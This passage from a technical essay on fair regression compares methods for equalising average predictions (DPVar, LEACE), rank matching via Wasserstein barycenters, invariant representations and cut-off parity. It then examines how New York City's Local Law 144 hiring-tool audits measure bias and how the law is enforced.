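1. On one part of the data, the inner network h learns to predict the regressor's current output from A, which estimates E[f | A].
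2. The training algorithm adjusts the regressor f to reduce its prediction error on another part of the data and the variance of h, and then returns to the first step.

The second step has to take into account that h would change along with f. The paper's first method, FBO, uses an exact formula for this. Writing ∂ for the change caused by a small adjustment to the regressor, and μ for the average of h,

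∂ DPVar = 2E[(h(A) − μ) ∂h(A)] = 2E[(h(A) − μ) ∂f]

The second equality holds by the tower property, because ∂h(A) is the average of ∂f among people with the same A. The penalty therefore lowers the predictions for people whose attribute goes with above-average predictions, and raises the others. The second method, ITD, instead works back through several training steps of the inner network to compute how h responds.

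The first test used simulated data in which the average of one feature varied with the attribute, while only the spread of another did. To make its average prediction the same for every value of the attribute, the regressor must rely less on the first feature but not on the second. FBO came close to the best possible trade-off over almost the whole range. A linear HSIC penalty could not detect the difference in averages, because the simulated averages followed a curve that had no overall correlation with the attribute.

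The main benchmark used 21 datasets, chosen from 105 before any fairness method was trained. Each dataset had between 3 and 20 "sensitive" attributes, which were ordinary numerical features related to the label and to other features. In each of 231 runs, and for each of three limits on DPVar, the winner was the method with the lowest error among those that met the limit. ITD won most often at all three limits. FBO came second at the strictest and loosest limits, and a smoothing method called GDP* narrowly beat it at the middle one. FBO and ITD were at a disadvantage because they used some of their training data only for the inner network.

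The benchmark does not test independent labels, because it includes only datasets where removing the attribute's influence noticeably raises the error. It also does not fully compare against kernel penalties, since its HSIC penalty was linear. A Gaussian kernel on the attribute would have required a table of 4.4 billion similarities for the largest dataset.

In the data on crime in American communities, the attribute was a profile of ten percentages covering race, age, foreign birth and limited English. FBO, ITD and the linear HSIC penalty had the best trade-offs over most of the range. The full search for a good HSIC model took about 0.6 seconds, against 9 for FBO and 47 for ITD, so the simple penalty was good enough here. At a moderate penalty weight, FBO beat GDP*, with a mean squared error 0.02 lower and a DPVar 0.06 lower. The combined objective improved in all five random splits, but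 the splits overlap, so they are not independent confirmations. At a high weight, ITD did worse than GDP* in all five.

### Equal averages through the inputs

A developer can also constrain a regressor through its inputs. A linear regressor has the form f = b + w·X, so its average in group a is b + w·E[X | A = a]. If every feature has the same average in every group, then so does every linear function of the features, whatever label the developer used to fit it.

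*LEACE* (2023) proves that equal feature averages are equivalent to several other conditions. One is that no feature is correlated with group membership. Another is that no linear predictor of a person's group does better than ignoring the features, under any convex loss. The paper also finds the smallest change to the features, in mean square, that achieves this with a linear transformation plus a constant. For an attribute with two values, write δ for the list of covariances between each feature and the attribute, and Σ for the covariance matrix of the features. The transformed features are

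r(x) = x − δ × [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − E[X])] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

The term in the first bracket is the best linear guess of the attribute from the features, up to scale. The formula subtracts a multiple of δ proportional to that guess. The developer needs A to compute δ but not to transform a new person's features. This is an advantage over collider regression in places where the law forbids adjusting scores by group.

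In the earlier example with X₁ = Y − A + noise and X₂ = Y + A + noise, the transformation leaves only the sum of the two features, in which A cancels out. If the only feature has an average that differs between groups, as in the music test with gender hidden, the transformation makes it constant, so it no longer helps predict the label.

Nonlinear functions of the features may still have different averages across groups. With the faulty test, scores average 0 in both groups, so LEACE would change nothing. But the squared score averages 1 in the measured group and 0 in the other. A nonlinear model could tell the groups apart almost perfectly by checking whether the score is 0. For deep networks, *LEACE* proposes transforming the internal representation at every layer. This keeps the linear part of each layer from using the attribute but does not make the network's final predictions independent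 of it.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out two further limits. The group averages are exactly equal only in the data used to compute the transformation, and may differ somewhat for new people. Information about the attribute can also remain among people with the same label. In tests with four image-recognition models and 85 pairs of characteristics in celebrity photos, linear classifiers could still infer the attribute among photos with the same label.

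He and colleagues prove that, for a yes-or-no label and attribute that are related, one cannot equalise feature averages both overall and among people with the same label without losing all linear information about the label. Suppose the averages among people with the same label do not depend on the attribute. Then

E[X | A = 1] − E[X | A = 0] = β × (E[X | Y = 1] − E[X | Y = 0])

where β is the difference between the two groups' shares of people with label 1. If β is not zero, the left-hand side can be zero only if the features have the same average for both labels, which makes them useless to a linear model. If the label is independent of the attribute, β is zero and the conflict disappears. Equalising the averages among people with the same label then equalises them overall as well.

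The same paper introduces a version of LEACE, called TC-LEACE, that equalises averages among people with the same label. The test used chest X-rays, where the label was a collapsed lung and the attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for it. Standard LEACE removed some of the information about the diagnosis along with the information about the tube. TC-LEACE restored most of the accuracy that linear models had lost, while revealing little more about the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. Another successor, SPLINCE, equalises overall averages while preserving the covariance between the features and the label.

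### Are equal averages enough?

One argument for requiring only equal averages is that full independence can remove differences people want. The DPVar paper gives the example of a service that recommends jobs. Groups may differ in how much they value remote work, flexible hours or a short commute. Forcing recommendations to have the same distribution in every group could therefore make them less useful to everyone. Requiring the same average salary would prevent the service from systematically steering one group towards worse-paid jobs, while still letting recommendations reflect those preferences. Averages are also easier to estimate than full distributions.

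However, equal averages can hide the kind of difference in spread that the faulty test produces. Li and colleagues point out that even with equal averages, everyone in the top 10 per cent of predicted incomes could have the same gender. The DPVar paper also warns against treating a low DPVar as proof of fairness.

Equalising average predictions can even make decisions less equal. In the age example, suppose the company hires everyone with a prediction above −0.5. Before the correction, it hires 77 per cent of the measured group and 90 per cent of the unmeasured group. Afterwards, the averages are equal and the regressor is more accurate, but the company hires 69 per cent of the measured group and everyone in the unmeasured group. The gap in hiring rates more than doubles, from 14 to 31 percentage points, although the same share of each group has ability above the cut-off.

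## Making the whole distribution of predictions equal

With equal average predictions, a company could still hire 69 per cent of one age group and everyone in the other. Demographic parity requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group, which rules out such gaps at every cut-off. *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning* (Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet, 2020) and *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2020) independently derived the most accurate predictions that satisfy demographic parity when the regressor can use the attribute.

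### Matching people by rank

The method starts from the optimal attribute-aware regressor f* and adjusts each prediction in two steps:

1. Find the person's rank, which is the share of their own group with a prediction no higher than theirs.
2. Look up the prediction at that rank in every group, and give the person the average of these predictions, weighted by the size of each group.

Suppose f* predicts salaries, and 30 per cent of staff are in group 0 and 70 per cent in group 1. Someone who ranks above 80 per cent of their group has a predicted salary of 40,000 in group 0 and 50,000 in group 1. After the adjustment, both receive 0.3 × 40,000 + 0.7 × 50,000 = 47,000. Chzhen and colleagues point out that such a pair can cost more than before (here 94,000 instead of 90,000). But the total wage bill stays the same, because for every three people in group 0 who gain 7,000, seven in group 1 lose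 3,000.

As a formula,

g*(x, a) = Σ_b p_b Q_b(F_a(f*(x, a)))

where F_a(t) is the share of group a with a prediction of at most t, Q_b(u) is the prediction at rank u in group b, and p_b is group b's share of the population. If no two people in a group have the same prediction, ranks run evenly from 0 to 1 in every group, so the adjusted predictions have the same distribution everywhere. Nobody overtakes anyone else in their own group.

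### What parity costs

The cost depends on how far apart the groups' distributions are. The squared Wasserstein distance between two distributions pairs their values by rank and averages the squared differences:

W²(F, G) = ∫₀¹ (Q_F(u) − Q_G(u))² du

This measure comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. When movement is measured by squared distance, pairing values by rank minimizes the total.

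The increase in mean squared error is the average squared Wasserstein distance between each group's original predictions and the common distribution:

E[(Y − g*)²] = E[(Y − f*)²] + Σ_a p_a W²(predictions in group a, common distribution)

Le Gouic and colleagues prove this as follows. Replacing f* with any other predictor g adds E[(g − f*)²] to the error. Within each group, g must have the common distribution, so the added error is at least the squared Wasserstein distance between that distribution and the distribution of f* in the group. The total added error is smallest when the common prediction at each rank is the weighted average of the groups' predictions at that rank, because an average minimizes squared error.

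*Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier* (2022) describes the two terms as the loss from what the inputs cannot reveal about the label and the loss from requiring independence. With two groups, the second term is

p₀p₁ × [(difference in average predictions)² + W² between the groups after subtracting each group's average]

The first part in the brackets is the error added by making the groups' average predictions equal. It is zero when the label is independent of the attribute, so all the added error then comes from differences in the spread and shape of the groups' predictions.

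A developer can also stop partway. Moving every prediction a fraction t of the way from f* to g* adds t² times the full increase in error and leaves (1 − t)² of the original squared distance. Going halfway therefore removes three-quarters of the squared distance for a quarter of the increase in error. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) uses the same geometry, moving predictions 1 − √α of the way to leave a share α of the squared distance.

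### The noisy test after the adjustment

In the example with a test that is noisier for one group, predictions are normal with average 0 and standard deviations of 0.894 in the precise group and 0.707 in the noisy group. The groups are equally large, so the common distribution is normal with average 0 and a standard deviation of 0.801, the average of the two. The adjustment multiplies predictions by 0.895 in the precise group and by 1.132 in the noisy group. The squared distance from each group's distribution to the common one is (0.894 − 0.801)² = 0.0088, so the mean squared error rises from 0.350 to about 0.359. Hiding the group raised the error to about 0.38 without achieving parity.

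With a cut-off of 1, the company now hires 10.6 per cent of each group, instead of 13.2 per cent of one and 7.9 per cent of the other. Equalised odds still fails, because people of the same ability have different chances of being hired depending on their group.

| Ability | Before, precise group | Before, noisy group | After, precise group | After, noisy group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 2.3% | 0.3% | 3.9% |
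| 1 | 30.9% | 15.9% | 21.4% | 22.2% |
| 2 | 93.3% | 50.0% | 88.6% | 59.2% |

The gap narrows for very able people and widens for people of average ability, because rescaling predictions does not make the test more precise. The predictions are also no longer calibrated. People with an adjusted prediction of 1 have an average ability of 1.12 in the precise group and 0.88 in the noisy group.

### When everyone in a group has the same prediction

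The faulty test gives applicants of above-average age a prediction equal to their ability and gives everyone else 0, so applicants in the unmeasured group are all tied and cannot be ranked by their predictions. Both teams' theorems assume that predictions have a density, which rules out such ties, but Le Gouic and colleagues extend the result by allowing random predictions.

The common distribution is then normal with average 0 and variance 1/4. Each measured applicant's prediction is half their ability, and each unmeasured applicant's prediction is a random number from the same distribution. The developer cannot use exact age to break the ties, because predictions would then depend on age. The mean squared error rises from 0 to 0.25 in the measured group and from 1 to 1.25 in the unmeasured group, so overall it rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Equalised odds fails here too, since a measured applicant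 of ability 2 always receives 1, while an equally able unmeasured applicant receives a random number that averages 0. Imposing equalised odds would raise the overall error to 1.

If the company has places for a tenth of all applicants and uses the original predictions, it hires the top fifth of the measured group, whose average ability is 1.40. After the adjustment, it hires the top tenth of the measured group and a random tenth of the unmeasured group, and the average falls to 0.88. With the noisy test, selecting equal shares reduced average ability only from 1.42 to 1.41. Parity lowers average ability much more when the test is useless for one group than when it is only somewhat worse for that group.

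In the music example with gender visible, the adjustment needs only a little randomness. In each gender, 47.5 per cent of people receive a prediction of 0.905, 5 per cent receive 0.521 and 47.5 per cent receive 0.093. The 50 men who receive 0.521 are chosen at random from the 525 who passed the initial test, and the 50 women from the 525 who failed it. The mean squared error rises from 0.085 to 0.093. A course that admits everyone with a prediction above 0.5 would then take 525 men and 525 women. But only about 7 of the 50 extra women would be expected to pass the final test, because nothing in the data identifies the talented women who failed the initial one.

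### Estimating the ranks

In practice, the developer has to estimate the ranks. Chzhen and colleagues first train any regressor on labelled data. They then split each group's unlabelled cases in half, using one half to find a new person's rank and the other to look up the predictions at that rank. To break ties, they add a tiny random number to each prediction, for example between −0.00001 and 0.00001.

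They prove a guarantee that holds for any data and any regressor, however inaccurate. At a given cut-off, two groups may differ in the share of people whose predictions fall below it. The largest such difference over all cut-offs has an expected value of at most 6/√(N + 1), where N is the number of unlabelled cases in the smaller group. This bound is 0.19 with 1,000 cases and 0.06 with 10,000.

Chzhen and colleagues say that such tiny random numbers do not harm accuracy, but their proof assumes that predictions are not heavily concentrated at any point. With the faulty test, the random numbers alone determine the ranks in the unmeasured group. The adjustment turns those ranks into scores with a standard deviation of 0.5, so an applicant who applied twice could get two very different scores.

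The experiments used 30 random splits of each of five datasets. The table shows results for random forests, with errors in each dataset's own units. The gap is the largest difference over all cut-offs.

| Label | Attribute | Mean squared error before | Mean squared error after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime rate | Race | 0.020 | 0.033 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| Law students' grades | Race | 0.046 | 0.064 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
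| Young people's grades | Race | 0.055 | 0.070 | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| School pupils' grades | Gender | 3.59 | 4.18 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| University students' grades | Gender | 1.31 | 1.49 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The gaps nearly closed, but errors rose by 14 to 65 per cent. The largest rise was in predicting crime rates, which averaged 0.35 in one group of communities and 0.13 in the other, so it is weak evidence of how much parity raises error when labels are independent of the attribute. Equalising the two groups' average predictions would by itself add about 0.012 to the error, nearly all of the observed increase of 0.013.

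The experiments also included the kernel penalty of Pérez-Suay and colleagues, which constrains only average predictions. When kernel regression predicted crime rates, the penalty left a gap of 0.25 with an error of 0.033, while rank matching left a gap of 0.09 with an error of 0.034. On the school pupils' grades, reducing the gap further came with a larger increase in error. The penalty left a gap of 0.14 with an error of 3.97, and rank matching left a gap of 0.03 with an error of 4.46.

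Like collider regression, rank matching adjusts scores by group at prediction time, so the same legal obstacle applies to it in American hiring. Chzhen and colleagues leave to future work the case where the regressor cannot use the attribute.

### Removing the attribute from a representation

Another approach restricts the hypothesis class to regressors that use only a representation Z of the features. Training makes Z independent of the attribute, so any such regressor satisfies demographic parity. A developer can therefore publish Z without knowing what others will predict from it.

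This is a much stronger requirement than parity for a single set of predictions, and it can reduce accuracy more. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* compared the two on Dutch census data, predicting who had a high-level occupation, with sex as the attribute. Accuracy here is the chance that the model ranks a random person with a high-level occupation above a random person without one, so guessing scores 0.5. Making only the predictions independent of sex reduced accuracy from 0.90 to 0.81, while making the representation independent reduced it to 0.71. The parity gap was under 0.01 in both cases.

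The paper tested representations on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. For the main results, it removed half of the positive cases from the group where they were rarer, so the labels depended strongly on the attribute. In the table, the parity gap is the difference between two groups' shares of positive predictions.

| Label | Attribute | Parity gap | Equalised-odds gap | Accuracy |
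|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | Sex | 0.40 → 0.04 | 0.28 → 0.40 | 0.89 → 0.79 |
| High-level occupation | Sex | 0.30 → 0.01 | 0.05 → 0.31 | 0.90 → 0.71 |
| High crime rate | Race | 0.43 → 0.05 | 0.20 → 0.28 | 0.85 → 0.67 |
| Credit default | Sex | 0.07 → 0.01 | 0.08 → 0.14 | 0.75 → 0.68 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | Race | 0.21 → 0.02 | 0.15 → 0.11 | 0.71 → 0.64 |
| Fluid in the lungs | Sex | 0.15 → 0.01 | 0.10 → 0.05 | 0.84 → 0.83 |
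| Enlarged heart | Sex | 0.13 → 0.01 | 0.09 → 0.05 | 0.85 → 0.84 |

Parity improved on all seven tasks. The equalised-odds gap grew on four of them and shrank on the other three, although the paper argues that improving parity makes equalised odds worse. When base rates differ, an informative yes-or-no prediction cannot satisfy both criteria exactly, but ordinary training may produce a larger equalised-odds gap than parity requires. On the X-rays, removing less information worked better for equalised odds. For fluid in the lungs, the gap fell from 0.10 to 0.02 at medium strength but rose to 0.05 at the highest strength.

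The paper also tests making the representation independent of the attribute only among people with the same label, which implies equalised odds. This reduced the equalised-odds gap to between 0.01 and 0.08 on every task except crime, where one group had fewer than 80 test cases, and accuracy fell by at most 0.03. Matching only the average predictions among people with the same label did not work. On the Dutch data, the averages became equal, but the gap grew from 0.055 to about 0.08.

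### How hard removal is

No method removed the attribute completely. The paper reports the best score that any of several classifiers achieved when predicting the attribute from each representation, where 0.5 again means chance. On the tabular data, the strongest setting reduced this score to between 0.52 and 0.58. On the X-rays, it fell from 0.98 to between 0.62 and 0.64, so the representations still contained some information about sex.

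Training against a critic, as in the photo experiments, left the score at about 0.95 on the X-rays, but the parity gap for fluid in the lungs still fell from 0.15 to 0.07. So a smaller gap is poor evidence that a representation no longer contains the attribute.

A smaller trial tested other methods on the same X-ray task, with one training run per setting. LEACE guarantees only that linear classifiers cannot predict the attribute, and the best classifier still scored 0.96, as high as with no removal. When LEACE was combined with nonlinear features, linear classifiers did almost no better than guessing, but other classifiers still scored 0.83 or more. An HSIC penalty met the paper's standard in one of five settings. In that setting, the representation had only two numbers and the model became less accurate.

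### Equalised base rates

The paper also resampled the tabular datasets so that the label was equally common in both groups, which makes a yes-or-no label independent of the attribute. In the resampled COMPAS data, 39 per cent of both black and white defendants had reoffended. An ordinary model without race among its inputs still had a parity gap and an equalised-odds gap of 0.14 each, and its average predictions for the two groups differed by about 0.06. This is the same kind of gap as in the music example with gender hidden, but in real records of criminal history, age and sex.

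If the label is independent of the sensitive attribute, a representation that is independent of the attribute among people with the same label is also independent of it overall, as with predictions. The two kinds of independence then no longer conflict, and predictions made from the representation satisfy both demographic parity and equalised odds. In one experiment with equalised base rates, the parity gap was 0.02 for representations independent of the attribute overall and 0.01 for those independent of it among people with the same label.

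The two kinds differed again when the same models were tested on data with unequal base rates. The first kind's parity gap rose to 0.19. The second kind's parity gap was 0.32, but its equalised-odds gap stayed small, at 0.03. A developer who expects base rates to change therefore has reason to prefer the second kind.

### Parity only at chosen cut-offs

A company that uses one cut-off may not need parity at all the others. In *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints*, Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026) propose requiring parity only at selected points. They note that European Union and British pay-reporting rules require medians and quartiles, and that audits of American lenders compare approval rates.

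One version of their method prescribes the share of every group that must fall below each cut-off. Another requires only that the share be the same in every group, and a third covers a whole range of cut-offs. In the first two versions, each person receives the value y, from a grid of possible predictions, that minimises

p_a (y − f*)² + Σ_m λ_{a,m} × 1{y ≤ z_m}

where 1{y ≤ z_m} is 1 if y is at or below the cut-off z_m and 0 otherwise. The number λ_{a,m} acts as a charge for being at or below that cut-off in group a, or as a discount if it is negative. People near a cut-off move across it, and everyone else keeps almost the same prediction.

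The savings can be large, as a calculation for the noisy test shows.

| Requirement | Added mean squared error | Share above 1 (precise, noisy) | Share above 2 (precise, noisy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 13.2%, 7.9% | 1.3%, 0.2% |
| Same share above 1 | 0.0001 | 10.6%, 10.6% | 1.3%, 0.2% |
| Same share above every cut-off from 1 upwards | 0.0030 | 9.5%, 9.5% | 0.6%, 0.6% |
| Same distribution everywhere | 0.0088 | 10.6%, 10.6% | 0.6%, 0.6% |

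Parity at the single cut-off changes the predictions of fewer than 3 per cent of each group, and the company hires the same people as under full parity. But if it later raises the cut-off to 2, it again hires from the precise group at more than five times the rate of the other group. Requiring parity throughout the upper tail prevents this and loses about a third as much accuracy as full parity.

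With the faulty test, requiring parity only at a cut-off of 1 adds 0.026 to the error instead of 0.25. This narrower requirement preserves more accuracy, but the company still lacks information about its unmeasured recruits and has to choose them at random.

Charpentier and colleagues prove that the expected violation at the chosen cut-offs is at most a constant times √(1/N) + K²/N, where N is the number of unlabelled cases and K the number of values on the grid. The bound does not depend on how good the original regressor is. A coarse grid makes predictions less accurate, so they suggest setting K to the cube root of N as a compromise. Their simulations used 201 values with 4,000 cases in total, which puts K²/N above 10, so the bound does little to limit the possible violation in those results.

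In the simulations and on the American crime data, they report smaller gaps at the chosen cut-offs, usually with less distortion than full parity caused. In the simulations, they measure distortion as distance from the original predictions rather than as error in predicting the label. They also argue that optimal transport can be sensitive to outliers and depends on the choice of cost function. The objection about the cost function is weaker for a regressor trained on squared error, because parity increases that error by exactly the squared distance.

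Charpentier and colleagues warn that badly chosen cut-offs can hide disparities elsewhere, and that small changes in score near a cut-off can have large consequences. Requiring groups to match at a quantile is equivalent to requiring them to match at a cut-off when predictions have a positive density around the chosen point, but not when many people share one prediction. With the faulty test, the median prediction is 0 in both groups, so a rule requiring equal medians is met. A rule requiring equal shares at or below a cut-off of 0 is not met, because that share is half of the measured group and all of the unmeasured group.

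## What a bias audit measures: New York City's rule for hiring scores

Auditors of hiring software face the same choice between averages and distributions as its developers. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires yearly audits of automated hiring tools. The first draft of the city's rules had auditors compare groups' average scores, but the final version has them compare the share of each group that scores above the median.

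### From average scores to the median

The law bars employers from using an automated tool to screen job candidates, or employees up for promotion, unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and wrote the rules for the auditor's calculations.

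The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio. For a tool that selects people, this is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If 40 per cent of Hispanic women get an interview and the highest rate for any group is 50 per cent, the impact ratio for Hispanic women is 0.8.

A tool that only gives scores has no selection rate, so the auditor needs a substitute. DCWP's *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (September 2022) proposed dividing a group's average score by the highest-scoring group's average. Its worked example was a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". Hispanic women averaged 47 and the highest-scoring groups averaged 86, which gave a ratio of 0.547.

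In December 2022, DCWP published a second proposal that replaced the average with a "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) kept this definition. In its version of the culture-fit example, 54.3 per cent of men and 44.7 per cent of women score above the median, so the ratio for women is 0.82.

The agency barely explained why it made the change. Both later documents list the new calculation among several revisions made in response to issues raised in public comments, but they don't identify those issues.

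One good argument for using the median is that a ratio of averages depends on where the scale starts. Adding 200 points to every culture-fit score in the first proposal would raise the ratio for Hispanic women from 0.55 to 0.86, but it would not change anyone's rank or each group's share above the median. Another is that auditors don't need to know employers' cut-offs, which helps because the rule lets several employers rely on one audit.

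But using the median can hide differences that averages would show. Suppose two groups are the same size, and half of each scores 40. The other half scores 90 in one group and 60 in the other. Half of each group scores above the overall median, so the ratio under the final rule is 1. The average scores are 65 and 50, a ratio of 0.77, and an employer with a cut-off of 70 would hire from only one group.

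### Both measures applied to earlier examples

When the label is independent of the attribute, the optimal attribute-aware regressor always gets a ratio of 1 under the first proposal, because its average prediction is the same in every group. The faulty test, which measures ability perfectly in one group and not at all in the other, shows that a ratio of 1 can mean little. The original example compared age groups, but the city's audits cover only sex, race and ethnicity, a set that *Null Compliance* (2024) calls narrow, so in this version the test works for only one sex.

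Multiplying each prediction by 10 and adding 50 gives the predictions an average of 50. A cut-off of 60 then corresponds to a prediction of 1 on the original scale, and a cut-off of 45 to −0.5. The table shows the impact ratios for the faulty test and for the test that is noisier for one group. The group with the lower rate is in brackets.

| Test | Averages | Share above the median | Share above 60 | Share above 45 |
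|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty test | 1 | 0 (unmeasured) | 0 (unmeasured) | 0.69 (measured) |
| Noisy test, group visible to the model | 1 | 1 | 0.60 (noisy) | 0.94 (precise) |
| Noisy test, group hidden from the model | 1 | 1 | 0.60 (precise) | 0.94 (noisy) |

With the faulty test, the median measure shows a problem that the averages do not, but only because of ties. Everyone in the unmeasured group scores 50, which is also the median of the whole sample, so nobody in that group is above it. If the rule counted people at or above the median, the rates would be 100 per cent in the unmeasured group and 50 per cent in the measured one, and the measured group would appear disadvantaged.

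A vendor could also add a tiny random number to every score. About half of each group would then score above the median, and the ratio would rise from 0 to about 1. An employer with a cut-off of 60 would still hire almost nobody from the unmeasured group.

With the noisy test, neither measure shows a difference between the groups, because each group's predictions are symmetric around 50. The averages are equal, and half of each group is above the median. Yet with a cut-off of 60, an employer selects more of the group with precise scores if the model is given each applicant's group, and more of the group with noisy scores if it is not. The city's audit would give the same result for both models.

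The median measure in effect checks for parity only at the median score, a cut-off few employers would choose. A vendor could achieve perfect parity on this measure by adjusting scores near the median and leaving the highest scores unchanged.

### The four-fifths rule

Many readers of an audit will compare its ratios with 0.8. This benchmark, the four-fifths rule, comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. A ratio below 0.8 counts as initial evidence that a selection procedure has a disparate impact, meaning that it disadvantages a group whether or not the employer intended it to.

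The psychologist Fred Oswald pointed out some oddities of the rule in a comment on the city's first proposal, published in DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022). Selection rates of 1.5 and 2 per cent violate the rule, although they differ by only half a percentage point, while rates of 76 and 95 per cent satisfy it despite a 19-point gap. In the second case, the first group is rejected nearly five times as often as the other (24 against 5 per cent), so the result depends on whether one compares selection rates or rejection rates.

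Whether an employer meets the four-fifths rule also depends on the share of applicants it selects. With the noisy test and a model that is given each applicant's group, an employer that selects more than about 23 per cent of applicants meets the rule. An employer that selects a smaller share violates it, even with the same test and the same applicants.

A single selection can change a small group's impact ratio substantially. In the final rule's example of a tool that selects candidates, the only ratio below 0.8 is for Native American women, at 0.789. The tool selected 7 of the 17 who applied, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The rule lets an auditor leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, as these women do. The published summary must still give the group's size and selection rate and justify the exclusion.

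The city modelled its calculations on the federal guidelines but set no minimum ratio. In the final culture-fit example, four of the seven racial and ethnic categories have ratios below 0.8, and the lowest is 0.58. The employer could publish these figures and keep using the tool without breaking the city's audit rule, though it might face a claim under other discrimination laws.

The federal guidelines may soon be rescinded. NT Lakis' *OPM removes Uniform Guidelines references from federal hiring regulations* reports that a Justice Department opinion of June 2026 concluded that their approach to disparate impact is inconsistent with Title VII, the employment discrimination law that the EEOC enforces. The government's personnel office then removed references to the guidelines from its regulations. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that in October the EEOC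 asked the White House to review a proposal to rescind them. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027 in its agenda, though other agencies could continue to apply the guidelines.

Rescinding the guidelines would not repeal Title VII. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the statute's disparate-impact provisions still protect workers against unfair screening by AI, and that the Trump administration is attacking this protection. New York's formula would also remain in effect, because the city wrote it into its own rule.

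The city may have to redefine its categories. The rule defines them by what employers must report on the EEO-1, a form on which companies give the federal government the race and sex of their workers. The EEOC (2026) proposed in July to abolish the form, and the Associated Press's *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026) reports that the agency voted on 8 December to end the reporting requirement.

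### Enforcement

The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that treats a score as one factor among several may therefore conclude that it needs no audit.

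In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of the first two years of enforcement. The Comptroller judged the city's system ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached DCWP.

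DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to investigate why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Relying on complaints is a serious weakness for this law in particular, because rejected applicants don't see the other applicants' scores or the employer's cut-off.

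The potential violations concerned the audits' quality and data, the auditors' independence and the publication of results. Better enforcement could correct these problems, but the median measure would still not detect the gap in the noisy test.

Enforcement may be getting stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research division at DCWP under its commissioner, Sam Levine. The alert lists algorithmic decision-making among the agency's priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

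### What each audit can miss

An auditor can learn little from averages or medians about the top of the distribution, where selective employers make their decisions. The hospital system NYU Langone Health told the city that it received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in one year, or about 29 for each post. If an employer selected the same proportion of applicants using the noisy test, with the group visible to the model, it would take 5.0 per cent of the precise group and 1.9 per cent of the noisy group. The impact ratio would be 0.38, but both of the city's measures for scores would still be 1.

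An audit at the employer's actual cut-off would reveal this gap. The final rule already requires a similar audit for tools that select candidates, but it requires only the median comparison for tools that score them. However, the result of an audit at one cut-off holds only for that cut-off. If the employer raised its cut-off from 60 to 70, the ratio would fall from 0.60 to 0.18. An auditor who doesn't know which cut-offs employers will use could publish the ratio at several, such as those that select the top half, tenth and hundredth of applicants.

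Even the right cut-off can give a misleading result if the auditor combines different jobs. Liz O'Sullivan, whose company Parity audits hiring tools, warned the city that a tool's results for nurses could hide discrimination against engineers. Suppose both jobs have the same number of applicants, half of them women and half men. The tool selects 60 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men for nursing, and the reverse for engineering. The impact ratio is 0.67 within each job but 1 for the two combined. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Dunham (2026) reports on a Stanford study which found that tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

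None of these audits compares scores with ability. O'Sullivan noted that a tool that doesn't work at all can approve every group at the same rate and so look fair. A comment in DCWP's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* similarly objected that nobody can evaluate bias without considering whether the scores are valid. If a developer adjusts the noisy test so that predictions have the same distribution in both groups, the impact ratio is 1 at every cut-off, but very able applicants still have a much better chance of selection if they belong to the precise group. To find that gap, an auditor would need a measure of ability from outside the test, such as later job performance, which employers usually have only for the people they hired.
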